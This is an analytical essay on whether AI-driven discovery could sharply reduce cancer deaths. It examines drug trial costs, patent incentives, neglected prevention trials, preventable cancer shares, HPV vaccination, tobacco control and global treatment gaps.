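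Better surrogates would probably save the most time. Replacing animal tests would save months, and the FDA has already begun to accept computer models in place of some of them. Animal tests sometimes fail to predict how a drug will affect people. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after taking an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. The regulator and ethics committee had both approved the trial, and an AI trained on the same animal results might have made the same mistake. Researchers now usually give a new drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the next, which adds only a short delay.

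In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, argue that faster discovery doesn't justify weaker proof. They think each requirement should settle a particular uncertainty. For a close copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory analysis can settle nearly everything, so a new trial adds little. An Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has tried in people needs a real trial, even if a model predicts with high confidence that it will work. They would also test AI models against patient outcomes, not just against other models.

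The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since Amodei also wants standards that AI methods would have to meet. They differ over how far a regulator should trust a new kind of drug because it came from a good source. Suppose two trials each detect 80% of the drugs that work. The usual trial lets 2.5% of useless drugs pass by luck, while a smaller trial, with 43% fewer events, lets 10% pass. The table shows how likely a drug that passes each trial is to work.

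| Share of drugs entering the trial that work | After the usual trial | After the smaller trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 47% |
| 50% | 97% | 89% |
| 80% | 99% | 97% |

If AI raised the share of working drugs from 50% to 80%, regulators could accept the smaller trial without approving a larger proportion of ineffective drugs than they do under the usual rules. Amodei is therefore right that the standard of proof should depend on how good the candidates are. But a trial with fewer events also gives less information about rare harms, and regulators would need evidence that 80% of the drugs work. If 16 of the next 20 AI-designed drugs succeeded in Phase III, the true rate could still be between 56% and 94%. Regulators would have to put those 20 drugs through trials of the ordinary size first, and would probably not have the results until well into the 2030s.

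## Who pays for a cure, and what that leaves undeveloped

Those trials are usually paid for by companies that hope to earn the money back. *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* cites a review of drug trials for common cancers published in major journals, in which about 90% of the trials had at least some company funding. Companies' sales expectations therefore largely determine which treatments are tested in patients.

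### What an approved drug costs

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, found that earlier estimates of the cost of developing one new drug ranged from $314 million to $4.46 billion. The best-known figure, about $2.8 billion, comes from confidential data on 106 products from 10 large companies. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* contrasts it with a study that used public accounts, mostly from smaller companies, and found a mean of $1.34 billion. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, estimated a mean of $1.31 billion and a median of $708 million for 38 drugs approved in 2019. A few very expensive drugs pull up the mean, so the median better reflects the cost of a typical drug.

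Most of the money goes on failures and on waiting. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a company spends $85 million on a cancer drug that succeeds, but it also pays for the candidates that fail. The table combines their costs per candidate with their success rates.

| Stage | Cost per cancer drug candidate | Candidates needed for one approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | $7.0 million | 24.4 | $171 million |
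| Phase I | $8.1 million | 16.6 | $135 million |
| Phase II | $14.5 million | 10.2 | $148 million |
| Phase III | $37.7 million | 2.7 | $103 million |

Regulatory review and studies after approval bring the total to $596 million. The cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk, then doubles it to $1.21 billion. Sertkaya and colleagues set that return at 11% a year, so a dollar spent ten years before approval has to bring back almost three. Of the final figure, the successful drug itself accounts for 7%, the failures for 42% and the cost of capital for 51%. (The 95% confidence interval is wide, from $625 million to $2.39 billion, and the laboratory costs are an extrapolation from an older study.)

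Suppose AI doubled the Phase II success rate of cancer drugs, from 27% to 54%, and changed nothing else. A company would then need about 12 candidates in the laboratory, 8 in Phase I and 5 in Phase II for each approval. Excluding the cost of capital, the cost per approval would fall from $596 million to about $370 million. Including it, the cost would fall below $750 million, because the savings come from early spending, which takes longest to earn a return. Drug development therefore looks short of money partly because companies know too little about which drugs work, and more intelligence might help with that.

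Stronger drugs would also make trials cheaper. Mulcahy and colleagues estimate that keeping one patient in a trial for another month costs a company about $6,500. At that price, a trial with 1,000 patients costs about $540 million if the drug's effect is modest and takes seven years to detect, but about $45 million if the drug is strong enough that seven months suffice. The real gap is smaller, because the $6,500 includes a share of the company's other research and patients who have finished treatment cost little to follow.

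Drug companies have not been earning much on research lately. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) puts the forecast return for the 20 largest at 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes drugs. Both are below the 8% to 11% that the cost studies assume investors could earn elsewhere. Cancer drugs seem to have done better than most. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* suggests that their returns may even have drawn too much investment away from other diseases, since about half of all drug trials in 2017 were for cancer. But within cancer, companies much prefer some kinds of drug to others.

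### Patents that run during trials

A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies file before human trials begin, because a rival might file first or a publication might make the compound unpatentable. Every year of testing then uses up a year of protection, and when the patent expires, generic manufacturers take most of the sales.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, modelled what this does to slow projects. Suppose a drug reaches the market T years after the patent filing, and let δ be what a benefit one year from now is worth today, as a share of its full value. In present value, the years of use that count are

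for the company: (δ^T − δ^20) / (1 − δ)

for society: δ^T / (1 − δ)

The company's profits stop when the patent expires, but patients can keep using the drug. With δ at 0.95, delaying the launch from year 8 to year 18 reduces the drug's value to society by 40% and its value to the company by 87%. American law reduces the company's loss by restoring half the time spent in trials, up to five years, provided that the drug ends up with no more than 14 years of protection. Even then, the loss in this example would be about 65%. The model also allows for managers who care less about the distant future than society does, which would make the loss larger.

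### Blood cancers and solid tumours

To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched a National Cancer Institute registry of trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records. They divided patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread, and used five-year survival as a stand-in for how long a trial would take. For example, a company-funded prostate cancer trial published in 2011 took 3 years in men whose cancer had spread, while one funded by the National Cancer Institute and published the same year took 18 years in men with early cancer.

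Patient groups with higher survival rates had fewer trials, about 9% fewer for every 10 percentage points of survival. The registry held nearly 12,000 trials open to patients with metastatic cancer but only about 6,000 open to patients whose cancer had not spread, although early cancers are easier to cure. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

That could mean that early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators have long accepted blood counts and similar measurements as surrogate endpoints. In a sample of 39 approvals, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% of those for other cancers. A trial in a blood cancer can therefore be short even if the patients live for years. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, and the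 number didn't fall as survival rose. From this, Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the wait by one year raises research investment, measured by the number of trials, by 7% to 23%. Teslo describes the 112% as additional private investment, but the figure includes publicly funded trials.

Even this doesn't prove that companies neglect slow projects more than they should, because society also prefers quick results. Comparing public and private trials provides better evidence. A survival rate 10 points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted over 20 years, but the registry named the sponsor for only about half of all trials.

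Budish and colleagues then estimated how many years of life faster trials might have saved. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more in blood cancers than in other cancers that had started at a similar level. If survival in the other cancers had improved as much, their five-year survival rate would have been 13 percentage points higher on average, adding about one year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that comes to 890,000 life-years, with a confidence interval of about 70,000 to 1.7 million.

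The 890,000 is an estimate of the total loss from long trials, including loss from the delay itself, so a better patent law would recover only part of it. It is also based on the assumption that other cancers could have had surrogates as reliable as blood counts. Doctors can sample blood far more easily than a tumour deep in the body, which may have made blood cancers easier to study as well as shortening their trials. Budish and colleagues answer that blood cancers with poor survival, where surrogates save little time, had about as many trials as comparable solid tumours. This is a good check, but it can't rule out that the blood cancers with better survival were also easier to study.

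More recent trials have continued to favor advanced disease. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that two-thirds of trials in these cancers enrolled patients receiving palliative treatment, and that industry funded three-quarters of the total.

### What companies leave out

Off-patent drugs are the clearest case. In 2012 researchers reported that patients with colorectal cancer whose tumours had a mutation in the gene PIK3CA lived longer if they took aspirin. Anyone can sell aspirin, so no company could expect to earn back the cost of a trial. Anna Martling of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and her colleagues eventually ran one in four Nordic countries, largely with public and charitable money, and reported the results in 2025. Among patients with the most common PIK3CA mutations, the cancer returned within three years in 7.7% of those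 who took a low daily dose and 14.1% of those on placebo. The trial was small, so the true reduction in risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to three-quarters. The idea had been in print for 13 years by then, and using AI to find it again would not have funded the trial.

Prevention trials must follow healthy volunteers for a long time. When Budish and colleagues wrote, the FDA had approved six products to prevent cancer, and each had relied on a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial. Tamoxifen was already sold to treat breast cancer when a publicly funded trial in more than 13,000 women at high risk of the disease showed that it roughly halved the number of new invasive cases. The FDA approved it for prevention in 1998.

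Very rare tumours have too few patients for drug sales at ordinary prices to cover the cost of a trial. American law offers seven years of exclusive sales and a tax credit for rare-disease drugs, and companies have responded strongly, but some childhood cancers are still too rare to interest them. Combinations are difficult to develop when rival companies own the drugs, because the companies have to agree on who pays, who owns the data and how to split the price, and each risks discovering a new side effect of its own product. Merck and Moderna reached an agreement for the melanoma vaccine, where both stood to gain.

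Publishing negative results brings a company no revenue and may save a competitor from repeating its mistake. Since 2007 American law has required sponsors to post the results of many trials, including negative ones. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford found that sponsors had met the one-year deadline for only 41% of the trials covered, and had posted results for only 64% at all. Better enforcement would be a cheap way to provide the data on failed trials that AI models need to learn from.

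### Would the AI money have gone to cancer?

Javorsky compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with $540 billion of AI spending in 2026. Her budget figure is right. The institute's *NCI Budget and Appropriations* gives $7.35 billion for 2026, $128 million more than in 2025. Her AI figure is too low if it means capital spending by the largest technology companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar total, nearly three times the level of two years ago. But these totals also include Amazon's warehouses and data centres for ordinary cloud software, so $540 billion may be a fair guess for AI alone.

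The institute's budget is also only part of what the world spends on cancer research. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* reports that drug companies invested well over $100 billion in 2024. If a third of that went to cancer, that share was more than four times the institute's budget.

There is little sign that AI spending took public money from cancer research. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Cancer Institute by 37%, to $4.5 billion, but Congress raised the institute's budget slightly. The 2027 request for the institute is 0.1% above the 2026 level, which would be a cut after inflation. Cancelling a data centre would not have changed these decisions, because they are political choices about federal spending.

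Venture capital is a more plausible place for AI to crowd out medicine, because some of the same funds back both. Javorsky wrote in March 2026 that biotech's share of funding was at a 20-year low, but that share can fall even if the amount biotech receives does not. Venture investors put roughly $24 billion into pharmaceuticals worldwide in 2024. If biotech kept receiving that much each year while total venture investment doubled from $300 billion to $600 billion, its share would fall from 8% to 4%. To show crowding out, Javorsky would need evidence that biotech companies raised less than they would have without the AI boom. Some AI money also goes into drug discovery.

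Her argument works better as a case for spending more on cancer. One per cent of the four companies' capital spending would double the institute's budget. At the inflation-adjusted cost per cancer drug, excluding the cost of capital, another $7.35 billion a year might eventually pay for about ten more approvals a year. If those drugs resembled Avastin, which lengthened median survival in advanced lung cancer from 10.3 to 12.3 months, they would hardly bring Amodei's 95% any closer. Trials of prevention and of off-patent drugs would probably be a better use of the money, since companies rarely pay for such trials.

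### Paying in other ways

Budish and colleagues suggest starting protection at approval, so that slow trials no longer shorten it. Biological drugs already get 12 years of protection from approval in the United States. The change would cost the government little at first, but patients and insurers would pay high prices for longer. Budish and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found little evidence that stronger patents lead to more research.

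The evidence for guaranteed demand is better. In 2004 the economist Amy Finkelstein found that policies which increased the use of existing vaccines led to 2.5 times as many trials of new vaccines against the same diseases. In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to pay for a product before it exists or before a factory can make enough of it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. In 2020 Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. They also found that poor countries' use of them caught up with the world average about five years sooner than their use of rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But the pneumococcal vaccines were close to ready when the programme began, as were the methods behind the COVID-19 vaccines that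 governments ordered in advance, so neither case is strong evidence that a commitment can produce a treatment nobody knows how to make.

Prizes have a weaker record in medicine. The FDA gives a voucher for faster review to companies that win approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease, and the company can sell it. In 2019 Thomas Hwang and colleagues found that the programme had not increased the number of such drugs entering human trials, although more of them went on from Phase I to Phase II. The maker of dinutuximab, an antibody for the childhood cancer neuroblastoma, received a voucher and sold it for $350 million in 2015. The National Cancer Institute had itself made the antibody for the decisive trial, in which 66% of the children who received it were alive without a relapse after two years, compared with 46% of the others.

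Public money can also fund the research that establishes surrogate endpoints. A company has little reason to fund this research itself, because the results help its competitors too. Budish and colleagues cite the Framingham Heart Study, a federal project that followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as causes of heart disease. Companies could then test blood-pressure drugs and statins by measuring blood pressure and cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks.

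For cancer prevention, governments would probably do better to pay for trials directly than to offer a prize. A company that discounts the future at 11% a year values a $10 billion prize due in 15 years at about $2.1 billion today, even if it is certain to win. A government can borrow at a much lower rate, so waiting costs it much less.

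## Cancer deaths that existing knowledge could prevent

More money for trials helps only with treatments that still need testing, but many people die of cancers that a proven and often cheap measure would have prevented or cured. These deaths are the most direct evidence for Javorsky's side, because preventing them requires no new discovery. *The Roadmap Forward*, the plan on her project's website, lists less smoking, wider screening and more vaccination among its priorities. André Ilbawi, who leads cancer control at the World Health Organization (WHO), told reporters this year that the usual story of scientific progress is true but "not the whole story", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Cancer cases are expected to nearly double by 2050, warns the WHO*.

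### The preventable share

*Global and regional cancer burden attributable to modifiable risk factors* (Fink, Langselius and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 7.1 million of the 18.7 million new cancers in 2022, or 38%, were due to 30 avoidable causes. Smoking accounted for 15% of all new cancers, infections for 10% and alcohol for 3%.

Rich countries have similar totals. *Clinical trials in cancer screening, prevention and early diagnosis* cites an older estimate of 38% for the United Kingdom. For the United States, Farhad Islami and colleagues at the American Cancer Society put the 2019 share at 40% of new cancers and 44% of cancer deaths among adults over 30. The share of deaths is higher because smoking causes so much lung cancer, which kills most people who get it.

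To calculate such a share, researchers need to know what fraction of people are exposed to a cause, p, and how many times more likely the exposed are to get the cancer, r. The share of cases due to the cause is then

p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

Suppose 20,000 people in a town of 100,000 smoke. Over some period, 15 in 1,000 smokers get lung cancer, compared with 1 in 1,000 non-smokers. The town has 300 cases among smokers and 80 among non-smokers. If nobody had ever smoked, it would have had 100 cases, so smoking accounts for 280 of the 380 cases, or 74%.

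Shares for different causes don't simply add up, because one cancer can have several causes. If air pollution accounted for 15% of the town's cases, removing both causes would prevent 1 − (0.26 × 0.85), or 78%, rather than the 89% you get by adding the shares. This assumes that the two causes act independently. IARC, the WHO cancer research agency that led the worldwide study, acknowledges that the study mostly made the same assumption, applied similar risks to every population, and left out some causes for lack of data. Because of those omissions, the true share may be higher.

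Nobody could prevent the whole 38%. The estimate compares the real world with one in which the exposure never happened, but people who have smoked for 30 years keep some of the extra risk after they stop. Fink and colleagues used exposures from around 2012 to explain cancers in 2022, so even a perfect policy adopted today would take a decade or more to have its full effect.

Knowing what causes a cancer also doesn't always mean knowing how to remove the cause. Excess weight causes many cancers, but WHO's *Global status report on cancer 2026* (2026) finds that no country has stopped obesity from rising. Better obesity drugs may do more about this than another decade of health campaigns, and finding them takes scientific research. Some of the "preventable" share therefore supports Amodei's position at least as much as Javorsky's.

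### HPV vaccination and cervical cancer

Cervical cancer is a much better case for Javorsky. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all of it, and the vaccine works extremely well.

England began offering the HPV vaccine in 2008, to girls aged 12 and 13 and for a time to older teenagers. Girls born in August 1990 were just too old to be offered it, while nearly 70% of those born over the following year had at least one dose. *Effect of the HPV vaccination programme on incidence of cervical cancer* (Falcaro, Soldan and colleagues, 2024) uses national cancer records up to mid-2020 to compare women born on either side of this cutoff, who otherwise differed little.

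| Age when offered the vaccine | Share who had the full course | Fall in cervical cancer (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 18 | 39% to 48% | 36% (28% to 42%) |
| 14 to 16 | 71% to 76% | 71% (64% to 77%) |
| 12 to 13 | 81% to 88% | 86% (76% to 92%) |

The last row rests on only 13 cancers, compared with about 90 expected at the old rates. The vaccine targeted two types of the virus that cause about 80% of British cervical cancers, and about 85% of the girls had the full course, so protection against those types alone would explain a fall of only about 68%. The rest of the fall probably comes from some protection against related types, and from the virus becoming rarer, which also protects unvaccinated women.

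The programme also helped women in poor areas most, preventing an estimated 192 cancers in the most deprived fifth of areas and 61 in the least deprived fifth. Tim Palmer and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had found no invasive cervical cancer among women in Scotland vaccinated at 12 or 13, though none of these women was much older than 25.

Evidence published this June shows that no woman in England aged 20 to 24 died of cervical cancer between 2020 and 2024. Without the HPV vaccine, about 23 would have, according to *HPV vaccine means young women are no longer dying from cervical cancer* from Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. The researchers suspect that the records missed a few deaths, as CIDRAP's *HPV vaccination eliminated cervical cancer deaths in young UK women* reports. They estimate that the vaccination programme has prevented about 200 deaths so far.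 Cervical cancer rarely kills women in their early twenties, so most of the benefit will come when these women reach their forties and fifties.

Cervical cancer kills roughly 350,000 women a year, most of them in poorer countries. Worldwide, only 33% of girls received a first dose of HPV vaccine in 2025, up from 17% in 2019, according to CIDRAP's *Slight gains made in global childhood vaccination rates, says new report*. That is 22.5 million girls, and about 45 million did not receive one. WHO's target is 90% by 2030.

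About 65% of girls live in a country that routinely offers the vaccine, according to Gavi's *The state of global immunisation in eight charts*. About half of these girls don't get it, partly because 15 countries started offering it only during 2025. Girls who miss the vaccine are therefore split almost equally between countries with a programme and countries without one.

Price explains much of the HPV vaccine's slow start. The vaccine went on sale in the United States in 2006 at more than $100 a dose, and Gavi didn't negotiate a price of about $4.50 for the poorest countries until 2013. Middle-income countries that don't qualify for Gavi's help have often paid much more. Supply then ran short, and in 2019 WHO's advisers asked countries to put off vaccinating boys so that more girls could have the vaccine. New manufacturers have since eased the shortage, as has the finding that one dose protects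 about as well as two.

The HPV vaccine is harder to deliver than most vaccines because health services in poor countries are set up to see babies, while healthy 12-year-olds rarely visit a clinic. Schools are the obvious place to find them, but many of the girls at highest risk have left school.

Some families also refuse the HPV vaccine. In 2013 Japan's government stopped recommending it after reports of chronic pain and other symptoms. Later studies did not link the symptoms to the vaccine, but coverage fell from about 70% to under 1%, and the government took almost nine years to restore the recommendation. Kate Simms and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the vaccinations lost by 2019 would eventually lead to at least 5,000 deaths. Even in England, where the vaccine is free and its benefits are well known, Gavi reports that 76% of girls had received it by age 15 in 2024–25, compared with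 about 90% before the pandemic.

Scientists isolated the most dangerous type of human papillomavirus (HPV) in 1983, and a vaccine followed 23 years later. Governments have had 20 years to deliver it, but they reach only one girl in three.

### Tobacco

Tobacco control took even longer, although the evidence was strong by the early 1950s and nothing had to be manufactured. In 1954 American cigarette companies responded to the first studies with advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, casting doubt on the findings and promising more research. US cigarette consumption peaked in 1963 at about 4,300 per adult. The US Surgeon General told the country in a 1964 report that smoking causes lung cancer, but consumption stayed near its peak for another decade. Lung cancer deaths among American men began to fall only around 1990.

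Information persuaded some people to stop smoking, including many British doctors, who quit soon after the early studies and well before their patients. Getting most people to stop took higher prices, advertising bans, smoke-free workplaces and help with quitting. The evidence is strongest for price. A 10% increase reduces consumption by about 4% in rich countries and by somewhat more in poorer ones. The separate effects of the other measures are harder to estimate because governments often introduced several at once.

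Progress has since sped up. WHO reports that 155 countries apply at least one of its recommended tobacco control measures to its highest standard, up from 44 in 2007. It estimates that tobacco use fell by about 27% between 2010 and 2025.

More intelligence would probably not have shortened this history if applied to cancer biology. It might have if applied to persuasion, but the tobacco companies could hire clever people too, and they had more money than the health campaigners. New science could still help by producing a much better drug for quitting. Nicotine is so addictive that most people who try to quit relapse, even with the best available drugs, so a much better one would save many smokers who keep smoking despite tobacco taxes.

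### The same cancer in rich and poor countries

Among women with breast cancer, 87% survive five years in high-income countries and about 42% in low-income countries, according to WHO's *Public health round-up*. Earlier diagnosis in rich countries inflates the gap somewhat, and cancer registries in poor countries often lose track of patients, but these problems are too small to explain a difference of 45 percentage points. Children with cancer face a similar gap. The drugs that cure most childhood leukaemia mostly date from before 1980, and the breast cancer drug tamoxifen has long been a cheap generic.

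WHO's report on cancer gives some of the reasons.

| | High-income countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that find more than 60% of breast cancers at an early stage | 91% | 28% of low- and middle-income countries with data |
| Women screened for cervical cancer within five years | 74% | 26% in low- and middle-income countries |
| Availability of cancer medicines in hospitals | 68% to 94% | 9% to 54% in low- and lower-middle-income countries |

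Patients in low- and middle-income countries are also four to five times as likely to die after cancer surgery, according to one study in several countries that WHO cites. About half of all cancer patients need radiotherapy at some point, but 23 low- and middle-income countries have no radiotherapy centre at all. Elsewhere the machines are often out of order. (The trend is upward, since 109 countries have more radiotherapy machines per patient than in 2020.)

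Some patients can't afford cancer treatments that are already available, and a better drug at the same price would not help them. Only 28% of countries include a basic set of cancer services in the care their public health system guarantees. In some places up to 90% of patients can't complete their treatment properly, and WHO names the cost to families as one of the main reasons.

### What would remain

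WHO's conclusion that the main problem "is no longer a gap in knowledge" but a gap between knowledge and action looks too strong given figures from its own cancer agency. *Avoidable deaths through the primary prevention, early detection, and curative treatment* (Langselius, Rumgay and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people diagnosed with cancer in 2022 would die within five years. It then calculates how many of those deaths would not happen if nobody had been exposed to five major causes (tobacco, alcohol, excess weight, infections and ultraviolet light), and if survival no longer differed between countries.

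| | Deaths within five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable by prevention | 3.1 million | 33% |
| Avoidable by earlier detection and better access to treatment | 1.4 million | 14% |
| Not avoidable by either | 4.9 million | 52% |
| All expected deaths | 9.4 million | 100% |

Lung, liver and pancreatic cancer kill most patients even in the richest countries, so giving everyone the care available there would save relatively few people with these cancers. This is why the 14% is lower than the survival figures for breast cancer might suggest. Breast cancer accounts for about 200,000 treatable deaths, more than any other cancer, while lung cancer accounts for 1.1 million preventable deaths.

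Langselius and colleagues give an uncertainty interval of 47.5% to 47.8% for the avoidable total, which is far too narrow to take literally. It doesn't account for uncertainty about which causes to include, and adding air pollution or asbestos would raise the total. As a forecast, the total is too high because it assumes that nobody smokes, drinks or is overweight. If governments prevented half of the preventable deaths and provided good care everywhere, they would avoid about 31% of all the deaths.

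*Shooting for the Moon*, a study of Canada, reaches a similar conclusion for a rich country with public health care. It projects that prevention and screening could avert 32% of cancer deaths among women and 33% among men by 2050. To halve the number of deaths, Canada would need to avert another 16% to 17% through better treatment and new discoveries.

The remaining deaths include most of those from pancreatic cancer, which kills about 470,000 people a year worldwide, and from brain tumours, which kill about 250,000. Smoking and excess weight cause some pancreatic cancers, but doctors know of almost no way to prevent glioblastoma, the most common malignant brain tumour in adults. A typical glioblastoma patient treated with surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy lives about 15 months. Cancers that have already spread when doctors find them cause many of the other remaining deaths. Even in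 the United States, about two-thirds of patients with such cancers die within five years.

Amodei's forecast of a 95% reduction in cancer deaths therefore requires a lot of new science. Even if every known measure reached everyone, new treatments would have to prevent about nine in ten of the remaining deaths. His forecast for new cases requires even more new science, since known causes account for only 38% of cases.

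New science, as well as better systems, could prevent many of the deaths in the first two rows of the table. A drug that cured advanced lung cancer, for example, would save smokers whether or not they had quit. But the drug would still have to reach patients. If it were only as available in poorer countries' hospitals as today's cancer medicines are, it would be missing at least 46% of the time. Many patients would also never learn they needed it, because 47% of the world's people have little or no access to the basic tests used to diagnose cancer.

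## Whether more intelligence can loosen the other limits

A cancer drug that requires a scanner, a specialist and a year of infusions will fail to reach many patients in poorer countries, whereas a nurse could give a single injection almost anywhere. More intelligence could therefore improve delivery indirectly, by producing treatments that require less equipment and staff. Amodei makes this argument about limits of every kind. He expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but thinks intelligence "increasingly routes around" them over time. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn, build instruments to collect missing data, or help to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

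Amodei claims that today's bottlenecks will change, so evidence about how they work now can't refute him. More useful questions are whether he has good reasons to expect faster discovery, and how past discoveries affected the other limits on progress.

### One major discovery a year

Major discoveries now come about once a year, and Amodei's forecast depends on making them at least ten times as often. Besides CRISPR, his examples include better microscopes, cheap DNA sequencing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it.

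Suppose these discoveries account for half of progress, roughly the least his estimate allows, and the other half continues at today's pace. Progress would then be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, or 55 years of progress in a decade, just above the low end of Amodei's 50 to 100 years. To reach the high end, the rest of biology would have to speed up nearly as much as the discoveries. He assumes it will because it mostly follows from them.

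His first piece of evidence is that the same people keep making them. A 2005 paper on optogenetics, which he does not cite, is an example. Three of its five authors went on to develop other major tools. Karl Deisseroth developed a way to make brain tissue transparent, Ed Boyden developed a way to enlarge tissue so that ordinary microscopes show more detail, and Feng Zhang developed CRISPR editing in human cells. This is unlikely to be luck. But they had also worked in the same well-equipped Stanford laboratory, and early success brings money and gifted students, so talent is only part of the explanation. The pattern also suggests that biology needs better scientists more than it needs extra ones, so millions of AI copies would help much less if they were merely competent.

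The long delay before CRISPR gene editing is weaker evidence than it seems that more intelligence would speed discovery. Amodei counts 25 years from the 1980s, but the Japanese researchers who found the odd repeated DNA in 1987 did not know what it did. In 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses. He had tried the same search before and found nothing, but the public databases had since grown. Several journals rejected his paper, which appeared in 2005. Scientists at a food company confirmed the immune function in 2007, and the decisive gene-editing experiment followed in 2012.

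So it took five years, not 25, to get from proof that CRISPR is an immune system to an editing tool. An AI that repeated Mojica's search every time the database grew might have saved some of the earlier years, but it couldn't have found matches to viruses that nobody had sequenced.

The delay to mRNA vaccines was mostly institutional. Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s trying to turn mRNA into medicines, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995 after she failed to win grants. She already had the idea, but funders misjudged it. A wiser grant committee might have supported her, so better intelligence could have helped, but only if funders had acted on it.

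Amodei also points out that successful projects often began on small budgets. But people remember the small projects that worked. Suppose 10,000 small projects each have a 1 in 500 chance of a major discovery, and 100 large ones each have a 1 in 20 chance. The small projects produce 20 discoveries and the large ones 5, so four in five discoveries come from small projects, even though 9,980 small projects failed. The returns to intelligence would be enormous if a better scientist could have picked out the 20 in advance. If the only way to find them was to try them all, ten times as many discoveries would take ten times as many attempts, and a shortage of laboratories would limit AI long before a shortage of ideas did.

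The same bias affects the claim that discoveries could have come earlier. In 1987 the CRISPR repeats were one of many oddities, most of which presumably led to no major discovery.

Finally, Amodei expects most of these discoveries to be independent, so AI could pursue many at once. But his own examples are less independent than that. Mojica needed cheap sequencing, and mRNA vaccines needed the fatty particles other researchers had developed to carry a different kind of RNA drug into cells. Because some steps must follow others, Amodei is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, though he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

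His timetable also assumes that developing a drug would take about a year from start to finish. At that speed a team could test a treatment, learn from the result and redesign it five to ten times within his forecast period, but at the pace of the melanoma vaccine it would get only one attempt. The forecast depends at least as much on this one-year development time as on the tenfold rise in discoveries.

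### Treatments that need less from institutions

The eradication of smallpox is the best historical example of getting around a limit. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but smallpox still killed perhaps two million people in 1967. Liquid vaccine spoiled within days in hot weather. In the 1950s Leslie Collier, at the Lister Institute in London, found a reliable way to freeze-dry it in bulk, and WHO later required batches to survive a month at 37°C. In the 1960s Benjamin Rubin of the drug company Wyeth designed a two-pronged needle that held a tiny dose between its prongs. It used about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and people could learn to use it in 10 to 15 minutes. Together, these inventions let vaccinators work in villages without refrigerators or doctors.

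A change of method helped as much as the new products. WHO had aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of people in countries with smallpox. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so his team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The disease disappeared from eastern Nigeria with fewer than half the population vaccinated. The world's last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

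Even so, the campaign against smallpox needed cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and India sent more than 100,000 workers from house to house. Some teams vaccinated people against their will. The disease was also an unusually easy target because it causes a visible rash and has no animal host.

Obesity is a closer parallel to cancer prevention. Dolly Theis and Martin White of Cambridge University counted 689 policies in the English government's obesity strategies between 1992 and 2020. Over roughly that period, the share of adults with obesity rose from 15% to 28%. In a trial published in 2021, people who took semaglutide, a drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for people on placebo. Both groups had counselling on diet and exercise. The drug reduces appetite, so it can work without any change in food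 advertising, school meals or town planning.

But GLP-1 drugs depended on companies and insurers. Pfizer dropped an early GLP-1 project around 1990 because it saw little demand for another injected diabetes drug. Semaglutide's maker had to run a five-year trial in 17,604 people to show that the drug prevents heart attacks and strokes in people with obesity. Semaglutide launched in the US as a weight-loss drug at about $1,350 a month, and a 2003 law barred Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from covering weight-loss drugs. Patients or insurers also have to keep paying, because people who stop treatment regain about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year.

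Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, solves a different problem, which is that many people don't take the daily pills that would prevent nearly all infections. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda that reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir became infected, compared with 16 of the 1,068 assigned to the older daily pill. Blood tests showed that most women in the pill groups took few of their pills, while more than 90% of the injections were on time. The new drug's main advantage was requiring two clinic visits a year instead of a daily pill.

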